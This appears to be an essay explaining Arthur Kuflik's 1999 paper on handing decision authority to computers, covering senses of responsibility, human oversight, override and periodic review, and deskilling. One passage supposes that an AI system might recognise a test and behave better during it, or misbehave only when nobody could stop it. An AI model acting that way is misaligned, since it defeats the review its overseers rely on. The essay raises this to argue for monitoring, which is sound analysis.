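# Arthur Kuflik on handing authority to computers

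## Kuflik's question and his six senses of "responsible"

In *Computers in Control: Rational Transfer of Authority or Irresponsible Abdication of Autonomy?* (1999), the moral and political philosopher Arthur Kuflik asked how much decision-making people may responsibly hand over to machines. People transfer authority when they let someone or something decide a range of matters on terms they can review and withdraw. They abdicate when they also give up the power to review and withdraw. Autonomy here means a person's capacity and standing to govern their conduct by their own judgment, not a machine's ability to run unattended. Kuflik answered that people may defer to a computer that knows better than they do, so long as they stay ready to check it and take back its authority. He added that they should keep some activities for themselves even where a computer would get better results.

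Kuflik studied at Harvard and Princeton and wrote the paper while in the philosophy department at the University of Vermont. According to his Columbia University staff profile, *Arthur Kuflik, PhD*, he specialises in bioethics and political philosophy and has been on the core faculty of Columbia's master's programme in bioethics since 2010. PhilArchive's *Arthur Kuflik* lists publications from a 1973 dissertation on community rules to commentaries on medical ethics in 2024, and only the 1999 paper concerns computers. That paper grew out of his earlier work on what people can and cannot give away. "The Inalienability of Autonomy" appeared in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 1984, and "The Utilitarian Logic of Inalienable Rights" in *Ethics* two years later. A right is inalienable if its holder cannot validly give it away, even by free consent. He had also written on compromise, and an encyclopedia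 entry, *Ethics as Compromise*, places his 1979 essay among the works that defend compromise as good in itself as well as useful.

"Computers in Control" appeared in the first volume of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, on pages 173 to 184, and John Weckert reprinted it in the anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007). Kuflik discusses computers that run other machines, such as factories, trains, planes and weapons, and computers that make decisions directly affecting people, in fields like medical diagnosis, economic management and criminal investigation. Programs of the second kind, then usually called expert systems, imitated the judgment of human specialists within a narrow field. His examples include an airliner's autopilot and the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose software gave a Texas patient a fatal overdose. He also discusses Durbase, a program that warned doctors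 when a patient's prescriptions clashed. Durbase only gave advice, but Kuflik saw that when people come to trust such a system, or have no other expert to ask, its output may acquire the force of a decision by default.

Kuflik thought it misleading to describe this as making computers responsible for more and more decisions, because a programmed computer carries out decisions that people have already made about which factors to count and how to solve the problem. He called the computer's decisions "implementational" and those of its designers and programmers "fundamental", and he placed the ultimate moral responsibility with the people. He suggested that the phrase still sounds right because "responsible" has several meanings, some of which fit a machine.

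### The six senses

The weakest sense is causal. After a hurricane, someone may call the wind responsible for felling an old oak and mean only that the wind brought it down.

A part has functional role responsibility when it does a certain job within a working system. The heart is responsible for pumping blood, and decomposing bacteria are responsible for recycling nitrogen in a forest. A heart can do its job badly, so this sense involves a standard of performance, which doesn't apply to the falling oak. But it doesn't imply that a failing heart has neglected a duty or owes anyone an explanation.

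Moral accountability is the sense on which the rest of the paper depends. An accountable agent is someone whom others can properly ask to justify what they did, and whom they can praise or blame for it. Kuflik describes a long and open-ended exchange in which the agent explains the conduct, gives reasons for it, weighs overlooked reasons that others raise, and sometimes concedes that those are stronger. The agent may also plead mitigating factors. An agent who has no good reason or excuse apologises and looks for a way to make amends. Kuflik allows that a computer might manage the explanation, and he leaves open whether a non-organic being could do the rest. He considers it "something akin to racism" to decide in advance that only organic beings could ever be accountable, because moral standing should depend on how a being functions, whatever its body is made of.

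Calling someone "a responsible person" is usually a compliment, and Kuflik labels this sense honorific. A driver who gives away the car keys before the first drink is responsible in this sense. The opposite is "irresponsible", which only an accountable agent can be, so a toddler who runs into the road is neither responsible nor irresponsible.

Role responsibility arises because people divide up tasks. For example, a lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers on one stretch of beach. Kuflik calls this sense an amalgam of the functional and the moral. The lifeguard contributes to a larger system, as the heart does, but also has duties and must answer for leaving the chair. Unlike a function, a role is something a person can accept, neglect or resign from.

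Oversight responsibility is the role of reviewing how someone or something else performs and of backing it up, overriding it or suspending it. If a car's power steering fails, for example, the driver can still turn the wheel by hand, with more effort. Kuflik imagines two automated systems, one that nobody can interrupt and one that people can shut down or back up. The people who set up either system are causally and morally responsible for how it performs, but only those who set up the interruptible one have kept what he calls a more "responsible" role. He does not assume that the interruptible system is always safer, and he writes that if the other is demonstrably more reliable, its makers deserve credit as responsible agents.

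The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had drawn up a better-known list of four senses, which Kuflik's notes do not cite. Hart introduced them with the story of a sea captain who gets drunk every night of a voyage and loses the ship with all aboard. The captain had role-responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew. He had causal responsibility for the wreck, though he blamed the winter storms. Courts found him liable, so he had liability-responsibility. Doctors judged him sane, so he had capacity-responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains this last sense as the ability to understand what the norms require, to reason about it and to control one's conduct accordingly.

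Kuflik leaves out legal liability and puts the exchange of reasons in its place; Hart's capacities are roughly what anyone needs to take part in that exchange. The sense Kuflik most needs for machines, functional role responsibility, has no counterpart in Hart, whose roles belong to people. The two also differ over the honorific sense, which Hart explained through roles, saying that a responsible person takes their duties seriously. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, objects that the role and honorific senses work differently. Someone who fails to earn the compliment may be irresponsible, but someone without a given role is just not responsible. A person can also be "legally responsible" for a child, but nobody compliments a parent by calling them legally responsible. Kuflik avoids this difficulty by listing the honorific sense separately.

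### A wrong dose of insulin

Suppose a hospital installs a computer that reads patients' blood sugar and sets their insulin through a pump. The hospital later buys new glucose meters that report in a different unit, but nobody updates the program. The program mistakes an ordinary reading for a very high one and gives a patient far too much insulin. Her blood sugar drops and she loses consciousness.

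Only two of the six senses plainly fit the computer. It is causally responsible, since its output drove the pump. The staff who switched the meters are also causally responsible, because a harm can have any number of causes. The computer also had functional role responsibility, because setting doses was its job on the ward.

Accountability only partly fits the computer. It may log the reading, the formula and the dose, which is an explanation of sorts. But a dosing program of this kind cannot respond to the complaint that a sudden jump in readings across the whole ward should have aroused suspicion, or make amends to the patient. The purchasing manager, the programmers and the doctor who approved the system can do both. Praise for being responsible and criticism for being irresponsible also go to people. The doctor acted responsibly if she tested the program on old records before using it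 on patients, and the manager acted irresponsibly if he swapped the meters without telling anyone.

Each person's role depends on what the hospital assigned. An engineer may have had to keep the program up to date, and a nurse to care for the ward. Whether the nurse also had oversight depends on whether she could stop the pump and whether the hospital had asked her to watch for signs of low blood sugar. If the pump accepted no human commands, nobody on the ward had oversight that night, and the people who chose the pump must answer for that lack of oversight.

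Kuflik's principle that people bear the ultimate responsibility does not settle which people, or how much each of them bears, and neither do the six senses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work he cites, counts this difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, among four barriers to accountability in computing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her point, the programmer who made the mistake is typically not the user whose action led to the harm, and groups make many of the decisions in between. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes the resulting "responsibility gap", in which it is tempting to blame the institutions that deploy a system or the developers who build it, but hard to make a clear case against either.

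In a note, Kuflik treats the involvement of many people mainly as an obstacle to each person recognising their share of responsibility. That seems right for the insulin case, since the manager, the engineer and the doctor can each owe the patient an answer without reducing what the others owe. But this view is less helpful to someone who has to divide the blame among them. Oversight has a practical advantage here, because a hospital can assign it to a named person before anything goes wrong.

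### The question

Kuflik used his six senses of "responsible" to state what he called the "Key Issue". He asked how much of a function or role accountable people, acting with due care, could allot to a computer without keeping oversight for themselves. He believed they could not hand over everything, including oversight, and still deserve to be called responsible. His reasons were ones he had first worked out in 1984 for authority over other people.

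Kuflik granted for the sake of argument that computers can be highly reliable, so that nobody could reject them merely for doing the job badly. He also left aside whether computers think or are conscious, because he thought people could work out a reasonable policy for relying on them without settling that question.

Kuflik does not discuss a difficulty with the words "or a role". A role in his sense includes accountability, and he held that the computers of 1999 were not yet moral agents, so strictly they could receive only functions. Yet later in the paper he writes of revoking a computer's "role-responsibility". This looser usage does little harm if we take it to mean that the machine gets a task that used to come with duties, while people keep the duties.

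Autonomy is relevant because Kuflik thinks of the people doing the allotting as agents who keep a "higher-order control" over the moral quality of their lives. An autonomous person need not deliberate about everything, and sometimes has good reason not to deliberate at all. She can also rely on others, who may be better placed to gather the facts, or even to consider them fairly and sympathetically. But she must be prepared to justify the course she took, including any decision to rely on someone else. A patient who takes a drug she does not understand is still autonomous on this account if she has good grounds for trusting the doctor who prescribed it.

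### Could the computer answer for itself?

William Bechtel, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued in 1985 that a computer could be responsible for its own decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he started from Daniel Dennett's account of intentional systems, which are things whose behaviour one can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and aims to them. Bechtel modified the account to argue that a computer's internal states could be about things in the world, as human thoughts are, and that a computer that made decisions based on such states could be responsible for those decisions. People would still have to answer for "preparing these systems to take responsibility".

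Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn denied that computers have the required states, relying on John Searle's Chinese room argument that manipulating symbols by rule is not enough for a program to understand them. John Snapper granted that computers can choose deliberately, but held that they do not choose voluntarily in Aristotle's sense because they lack attitudes such as regret towards their choices. Snapper's objection comes closest to Kuflik's idea of accountability, since an agent that cannot regret a decision can hardly apologise for it.

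The sharpest disagreement with Kuflik is about machines that change themselves. The philosopher James Moor had pointed out to him that a computer can evolve beyond its original program, so its programmers' original decisions may no longer matter much. Kuflik replied in a note that if people programmed the computer to evolve, they must "in some sense" still bear the ultimate responsibility for what follows. Bechtel (1996), in *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, had already argued against holding designers responsible for what such machines do if they took due precautions. Larry May had suggested to him that designers who knowingly build unpredictable agents are like people who get drunk, whom we hold responsible for having become drunk. Bechtel preferred to compare designers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their adult children do if they brought them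 up as well as they could.

If Bechtel is right, Kuflik's reply to Moor is much weaker, and so is his claim that computers only implement what people have decided. A computer could then hold a role in the full sense, including its duties, and an inquiry into the wrong dose would question the computer as well as the people involved.

Kuflik's case for oversight would survive even if computers became moral agents. He accepts in a late note that they might one day, and adds that his argument against giving them irrevocable authority applies equally to giving it to a fellow human. Bechtel agreed that people cannot responsibly hand all responsibility to computers. Even if the comparison with parents holds, it concerns blame for making a system, whereas the hospital is using one. A hospital still has to monitor a surgeon's results even though it bears no blame for her upbringing.

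## Why authority can be lent to a computer but not given away

Kuflik first argued against giving up one's own judgment in "The Inalienability of Autonomy" (1984), which concerned people who hand themselves over to others. He explains what he took from that essay in two notes to the 1999 paper, which Weckert reprinted. In one, he says he is following the essay when he writes of the "higher-order control" that responsible people should keep over their lives. In the other, he says he is applying to computers an argument he had used against "abdication in favor of fellow-humans."

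### Relying on others without surrendering to them

Kuflik describes two habits that let a person keep higher-order control without constantly deliberating. She stays passively alert to prominent signs that something has gone wrong, and from time to time she thoroughly reviews her life and principles. For example, someone who entrusts her savings to an adviser needn't approve every trade. But she would act at once if she heard that the police had arrested him, and once a year she might go through the accounts and consider whether to keep him on.

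The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that one takes as one's own, free of manipulation. Kuflik also requires an autonomous person to be ready to justify her choices.

In *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff denied that an autonomous person could accept anyone's authority. He defined authority as the right to command and be obeyed, and obeying as doing something because someone has commanded it. An autonomous person may do what others tell her, but never merely because they told her to. Wolff imagined a sinking ship whose captain is giving orders for the lifeboats. A passenger who complies because disobedience would cause harmful confusion has made up his own mind, so in Wolff's view he has not accepted the captain's authority.

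Kuflik's patient resembles this passenger. She follows her doctor because she judges the doctor reliable, and she would stop if she no longer did. So part of the disagreement is only about the word "authority", which Kuflik also uses for conditional arrangements. But Wolff thought that a patient who puts herself in a doctor's hands gives up some of her autonomy, though only in matters of health, while Kuflik thinks she can keep all of it. Kuflik seems to be right. Nobody can check all of medicine for herself, and a person who refused every treatment she couldn't assess would have less control over her life.

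Some deference amounts to surrender. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett discusses Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is happy to count her husband's wishes as more important than her own. She treats the fact that he wants something as a strong reason to do it, whatever it is. Garnett calls this a form of rule by another person and distinguishes it from deference to experts. A patient usually treats a doctor's advice as evidence about what will make her better, so she has a reason to ignore it if the evidence turns against it. Kuflik makes a similar point about an autopilot. He says it would be foolish to let the plane fly into a mountain because we assume that the computer, being more reliable than people, must have found the best path.

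If autonomy is inalienable, an attempt to surrender it has no force, which is a stronger claim than that surrender is unwise. John Stuart Mill's classic example is a contract to sell oneself into slavery. He considered it void because the person who signs it "abdicates his liberty", which defeats the purpose of leaving people free to choose. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, prefers to explain the case through a person's capacity to reflect on how to live. Sneddon argues that people have a right to rule themselves because they have this capacity, so they keep the right after signing a contract because they still have the capacity. Sneddon adds that turning one's treatment over to a physician can serve self-rule, since good health helps people control their lives.

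Garnett disagrees in part. He thinks a person can autonomously choose a deferential life, even though she will have less autonomy in that life. Kuflik's 1999 wording is easier to defend against this view, because he says only that people "cannot reasonably relinquish" oversight.

A person who signs a slavery contract can walk away, because the contract is void and no court will enforce it. The law cannot help in the same way if someone builds a computer that accepts no further commands. People therefore need to keep the practical means of stopping a computer as well as the right to stop it.

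### The argument for oversight

Kuflik does not number his premises, but one can reconstruct the argument for his second main conclusion as follows:

1. Deferring to an expert, human or machine, is itself a decision, and the person who makes it must be able to justify it.
2. The justification lasts only as long as the expert does what people authorised it to do.
3. Every expert is fallible, and people can find out whether one is still performing properly only by checking.
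4. People who were competent to grant the authority are also competent to review how the expert uses it, unless their own faculties have since declined.
5. Therefore they must keep the power to review the expert and to withdraw its authority.

Premise 1 is part of Kuflik's account of autonomy, for which he cites his 1984 essay. He applies it to moral questions as well as technical ones, and allows for a "division of moral labor". Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, accepts that it can be right to defer on an urgent moral question, but objects to holding moral beliefs indefinitely on someone else's word. Suppose Tammy takes her view about eating meat from Sam. She may be able to give moral reasons for it if asked, but she holds it because she trusts Sam. Knutzen finds that disappointing, though nobody would mind if she relied on Sam for facts about arctic foxes. If he is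 right, a hospital that lets a computer rank patients for transplants needs someone to think through the reasons for the ranking, as well as evidence that the computer usually ranks them well. Kuflik's idea of accountability as an exchange of reasons seems to require this too.

To illustrate premise 2, Kuflik says patients delegate "a kind of conditional decision-making authority" to doctors. He does not cite the 1984 essay for this premise.

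For premise 3, Kuflik relies on evidence about software, all of it published after 1984. One software engineer reported that a 100-line module contained 38 million possible paths, 500,000 of which the program could follow on valid input. Nobody could test them all in advance, so some faults would appear only in use. James Moor had suggested in 1979 that reviewers check a computer's record of decisions and the justifications it gives for them. The justifications matter most where decisions are too rare to leave much of a record.

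Kuflik credits the 1984 essay for the line of argument in premise 4, which is the easiest premise to doubt. He makes an exception only for people whose faculties decline. But people can also lose the ability to judge a computer because its makers have changed it, or because everyone who used to do the job by hand has retired. These cases don't justify giving authority away, because if people can no longer tell whether the computer is performing properly, the first three premises imply that they no longer have good grounds for deferring to it. They should regain the ability to review it or leave less to it.

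### Override and review

Kuflik distinguished the power to override a single decision before it takes effect from the power to review periodically whether a computer should keep making decisions. He thought people might in rare cases do without the first, but never without the second. Moor had called it a "dubious maxim" that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. Kuflik thought the two probably agreed, because Moor also said that people have "a continuing responsibility" to question the competence of computers and the values they serve.

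An unlimited power to override can do harm. Suppose a computer makes 10,000 decisions, of which ten are wrong. A human overseer catches all ten, but she also mistakenly overrides one in every hundred sound decisions. She will stop ten bad decisions and about a hundred good ones. That may be worthwhile if a needless stop wastes a few minutes and a missed error could kill someone, but not if the needless stops are also dangerous.

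For this reason Kuflik preferred an override for clearly defined emergencies. A pilot should not overrule a normal flight path because he is bored or thinks he could save 5% on fuel, but he should act if the plane is heading into Mount Baldy, near Los Angeles. Someone had suggested to Kuflik that with such a reliable computer, the pilot was more likely to be hallucinating than the computer was to be wrong. Kuflik replied that the pilot could ask the co-pilot, the flight attendants and any passengers who had flown planes whether they saw the mountain too. He also suggested that the override might require codes from two crew members.

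Kuflik compared lending authority to a computer with how sensible patients trust doctors. They trust a well-recommended physician, but stop if the physician is drunk, rambles incoherently or proposes sex as a treatment. Nobody needs medical training to notice such failures. Kuflik traced the opposite view, that the greatest expertise deserves unconditional obedience, to Plato's *Republic*.

A doctor who prescribes slightly too much of a drug for years is harder to catch. Each prescription looks reasonable to the patient, but a hospital that compares the doctor's results with colleagues' results may find the pattern. Periodic review works better for small errors like these and for decisions that come too fast for anyone to judge one by one. Override works better for a sudden and obvious failure that would do lasting harm, provided someone has time to act. In the insulin example, a nurse who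 sees a patient losing consciousness needs to be able to stop the pump, while a pharmacist reviewing a month of doses might discover that the program gives everyone a little too much.

Patients also have a power that Kuflik's comparison leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient can veto some treatments against the will of many expert physicians. It lists self-ownership and freedom from domination among the justifications, and neither depends on the patient knowing better than the doctors. A pilot has no such claim against an autopilot. He holds the override for the passengers' sake, so he should have it only if it makes them safer.

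### Overseers who know less than the machine

An override is of little use to someone with no good reason to use it. In 1998 the computer ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people who work with expert systems are often in this position, which he called "epistemic enslavement". Rooksby (2009) explains his account in *How to be a responsible slave*. The worker has good reason to trust the system but cannot assess its claims herself. Nobody can follow everything the computers are doing, and the software may contain errors. She has to decide quickly, without outside help, and she cannot question the system as she might question a human expert. Van den Hoven concluded that such a worker cannot think for herself about what to do or fully account for it afterwards, and so is not morally responsible if disaster follows.

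Rooksby replies that most people depend on experts in much the same way, as when they trust a mechanic with their car. She also denies that this dependence destroys a worker's judgment. Suppose an air traffic controller sees a plane heading for a runway that the computer reports as clear. The controller may act on the report because the computer is usually more reliable than she is, but she need not believe it. If she turns out to be wrong, she can argue that deferring was reasonable, but not that the computer compelled her. Workers can also often choose how to act on the information. French police officers once shot and killed a driver after a computer wrongly identified the car as stolen. Even if they could not have known about the error, they could presumably have responded less violently.

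Kuflik would probably tell the controller to trust her eyes. A plane on the runway is an obvious emergency, and delaying another plane is much less harmful than risking a collision. But this reply works only when the overseer can see something the computer has missed.

When an employee cannot check the system while using it, the better reply is that the checking can be done at another time. Van den Hoven himself held that workers have a duty to ensure in advance that they can do their jobs without causing harm. Rooksby thinks it unfair to place this whole duty on each individual, since a junior employee can hardly find bugs that the designers missed or investigate whether her superiors are feeding the system false information. Rooksby assigns the duty first to the organisation, which can appoint monitors or commission an outside assessment. Employees are rarely under pressure all day, and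 in quieter hours they can notice and report oddities if their employer gives them time, training and a safe way to complain.

Rooksby does not cite Kuflik, but her proposal fits well with his periodic review and improves on it by specifying who should carry it out. She accepts that some workers will still not be responsible for what they do under pressure. In those cases, the people who arranged the work bear more responsibility.

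### Ulysses and the doomsday machine

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed. This seems rational, even though he gives up the power to act on a change of mind. One might conclude that people can also have good reason to bind themselves to a computer they cannot overrule.

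But Ulysses expected to lose his judgment for a while, and Kuflik makes an exception for people whose faculties decline. Ulysses also had oversight. The wax in his crew's ears protected their judgment, and they could have untied him if the ship had caught fire. He lent them his power to decide for a few hours. A gambler who installs software to block betting sites could do something similar by giving the password to a friend.

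Nuclear deterrence is a harder case, because a threat to retaliate may work better if nobody can call it off. In 1994 Valery Yarynich, a retired Russian colonel, responded to a report that Russia had a secret computerised system that could launch its missiles even if its top commanders were dead. He insisted that the decision lay with a human crew deep underground, who were subject to several checks. Kuflik thought Yarynich was right to be uncomfortable with a computerised weapons system "beyond all human reconsideration". He also mentions a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar station in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should act.

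Kuflik's argument leaves open whether an irrevocable threat could ever be worth the risk. Someone might accept a small chance of accidental war in return for a large reduction in the chance of attack. But they would need to be very confident that they had foreseen every way the machine could go wrong, unlike the designers of the 1960 system, who didn't account for the moon.

### Letting one computer review another

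If a computer can make decisions better than people, perhaps another computer can also review those decisions better. Kuflik could accept much of this. A bank might sensibly use one program to search for mistakes in millions of decisions made by another. But the bank would then have to justify deferring to the reviewing program too, and a third program added to check the second would need the same justification. At some point people have to judge whether the whole arrangement is working, even if that takes them only a few days a year.

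There is also a practical reason not to rely on computers alone. Engineers have tried to make software safer by having separate teams write different versions and using the result that most versions agree on. Kuflik cites experiments in which the teams often made the same mistakes, so the versions tended to fail together. A program that reviews another may also miss its errors if both are built on the same assumptions. Extra computers can also introduce new faults. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth as a backup, and a software problem caused by this added complexity delayed its launch.

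### Systems that recognise a test

Periodic review works only if a system behaves the same way under review as it does the rest of the time. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. The cars did well in the laboratory, but researchers who measured their exhaust on ordinary roads found far more pollution. An AI system that can recognise a test might also behave better during it, perhaps without anyone having programmed it to.

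The best response is to judge a system by its real work, using evidence that it cannot influence. A hospital should check patients' later blood tests as well as its dosing program's results on sample cases. If this evidence still cannot settle whether the system is doing what people authorised it to do, premises 1 and 2 count against deferring to it. Kuflik took a similar view of software that nobody could test adequately. He wanted to limit computer control mainly to work where mistakes would not endanger lives. He said that where direct human control would be even less reliable, people might still need an override or a backup.

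A system could also work well for years and misbehave only when the stakes were high or nobody could stop it in time. No review of its past work would reveal this, so people would have to limit in advance how much damage it could do. Kuflik considers one such limit in a note about radiation-therapy machines. The manufacturer could build the hardware so that it cannot deliver a very large dose, whatever the software does. He thinks this might prevent a single catastrophic overdose but not a series of smaller ones, and he sees no comparable barrier that would keep an airliner from hitting a mountain.

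## Human error, lost skill and the tasks we should keep

Kuflik distinguishes two objections to putting computers in control. The first is that computers are not reliable enough, because fallible people design them. Better engineering might answer this. The second, which better engineering cannot answer, is that people should do some things themselves even if a computer would do them better.

### Fallible designers

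Kuflik accepts that computers have larger memories than people, work faster and don't tire. But he thinks human fallibility limits how far people can overcome their own unreliability by building complex devices. He is more cautious in the paper, where he writes that there "may be limits", than in the abstract, where he writes that "we are limited".

Kuflik's evidence mostly concerns how hard it is to know that software is reliable. He doesn't deny that fallible people can make things more reliable than themselves, just as someone who can't draw a straight line freehand can still make a ruler. Engineers who test a beam under a few loads can estimate how it will behave under the loads in between, because a slightly heavier load bends it only slightly more. In software, by contrast, a tiny change can have enormous effects. Kuflik cites Mariner I, the first American interplanetary spacecraft.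 One wrong character in the specification of its rocket's control program sent the rocket off course, and both rocket and spacecraft had to be destroyed.

Proof checkers can avoid some of this difficulty. People or AI systems can write mathematical proofs in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so a reader can trust a very long proof without trusting whoever wrote it. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent, which is calculated from a square table of numbers much like the better-known determinant, but without the minus signs. Under the theorem, no method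 can compute the permanent using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

People have built a proof checker, Lean, that catches mistakes they would miss themselves. But Lean establishes only that the proof supports the formal statement, and people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. If someone defined the permitted calculations in Lean and accidentally excluded negative numbers, Lean would accept a correct proof of the resulting theorem, but that theorem would be a weaker result that mathematicians have known since the early 1980s.

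People also need to check a proof's assumptions. Reservoir, an index of Lean projects, includes an attempted proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The main theorem has "unconditional" in its name, yet the project adds two axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Another project on Reservoir has inconsistent assumptions and does not prove P ≠ NP, according to its own notes. Any statement can be proved from inconsistent assumptions, so Lean's acceptance of that project's proof is no evidence that the theorem is true.

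Reading the statements is still much easier than checking the proofs. In the release described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader who wants to check the translation into Lean has twelve statements to read, compared with 249 pages of mathematics.

Kuflik anticipated part of this point in a note citing the software engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned against equating reliability with safety because most safety-critical software errors come from mistaken requirements. In the insulin example, a proof could have shown that the dosing program followed its formula exactly, but the patient would still have received the wrong dose because the formula assumed the old meters. So proof checkers greatly weaken Kuflik's claim about what fallible people can build, but not his worry that people may ask for the wrong thing.

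Kuflik also assumed that a program's competence came from the experience and insight of the people behind it. This was not true even of some early programs. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, describes a checkers program by A. L. Samuel that learned which features of a position mattered by playing many games, sometimes against itself, and eventually beat a champion. Samuel didn't need to be a champion himself, so his skill didn't limit the program's.

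Moor contrasts clear standards with fuzzy ones. It is easy to tell who has won a game of checkers, but nobody can say for certain whether someone chose the right career. When a system learns a task with fuzzy standards, people can introduce mistakes through the examples they choose, the labels they attach and the measure of success they set. There is also no exact definition of a good career for a proof checker to use.

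Even when people can eventually find out the right answer, a learned system may do badly outside the setting where it was developed. Sánchez's (2026) review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that a model for detecting sepsis scored only 0.63 in an outside test after hospitals had begun using it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A system that learns from data isn't limited by what its designers know about the task, but they still need to test it where people will use it.

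### Losing the feel for the work

Kuflik makes a separate claim about lost skill, which could be true even of a computer with no faults. He warned that if people rely on programs so much that they lose touch with the experience behind them, their fallibility "is magnified rather than mitigated". His example comes from the engineer Henry Petroski. When engineers calculated stresses by hand, they had time for only a limited analysis and generally made structures stronger than necessary. Computers let them trim every part to the minimum weight. If someone then enters a wrong description of the structure, the structure has less spare strength to make up for the mistake. An engineer with no feel for the structure is also unlikely to notice that the numbers look odd.

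Skill can matter most when the machinery fails. Kuflik repeats Leveson's story of a Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel over Canada. The pilot landed it safely using his experience as an amateur glider pilot.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marked possible polyps on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the change with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after it. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

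Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was not significantly different from the rate before the change. If AI caused the fall, the doctors had become dependent on it without finding more adenomas than they used to.

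But the study was observational, and something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many of these examinations as before. The doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

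A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

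The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case the Polish doctors may have got into the habit of waiting for the computer's marks, without forgetting how to look for polyps. That would be less worrying than a permanent loss, but a doctor whose AI fails halfway through an examination needs to be able to look properly straight away.

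In a letter about the Polish study under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors may also turn their attention to other parts of the job. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and his co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating". The evidence so far makes Kuflik's warning plausible but doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how long it lasts. Regular practice seems a sensible precaution wherever people may have to take over from the computer.

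### The gift and the crossword

Kuflik begins his second complaint with an imaginary service called Gift-Perfect. A user types "birthday gift for Mom", and the program works out what would make her happy, orders it and pays from the user's bank account. Kuflik thinks this would miss much of the point of giving a present, even if the mother got exactly what she wanted, because a present should also express the giver's care for her.

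Effort alone is not enough, since a man may go to great lengths to find a present that he would love but his friend would not. Kuflik also thinks results matter, and remarks that O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi" would lose most of its pathos if they didn't. In the story, a husband and wife each sell something precious to buy the other a present, and the sacrifices make both presents useless.

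His other example is the daily crossword. A computer might finish it faster and more accurately, but people do crosswords for the fun and challenge of working out the answers.

The crossword matters mainly to the person solving it. If she gets bored and looks up the last three answers, she loses only some of her own fun. A present involves someone else. A mother may be hurt to learn that her son spent four seconds on hers, and he can't make this all right by deciding he doesn't enjoy shopping. But he can leave much of the work to a computer and still give a thoughtful present. If he remembers that she has started painting again, he can let a program find the cheapest easel.

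Kuflik says that a computer may be the better choice for tedious work, even when it is less reliable than people, if mistakes would do no serious harm.

### Could a consequentialist agree?

Kuflik uses these examples against consequentialism, the view that only outcomes decide whether an act or way of life is good. He compares them with the thought experiment of an "experience machine", which would fill someone's life with satisfying but illusory experiences. People who wouldn't want such a life care about really doing things, not only about how their lives feel.

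Kuflik ends the paper by imagining machines that are kinder and more just than any human being. He doubts that stepping aside for these machines or serving them obediently would fit what morality is about, though people might have reason to do so if all that mattered was that good deeds got done. He suggests that a decent person should try to live honestly, justly and kindly, and encourage others who can live that way to do so.

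A consequentialist can reply that doing the task is part of the outcome. A mother who has a scarf her son chose is in a different situation from one who has an identical scarf that Gift-Perfect chose, and a consequentialist may consider the first better. The same goes for a morning spent solving a crossword. I think this reply answers both examples. They count only against someone who cares about nothing but finished products or pleasant experiences.

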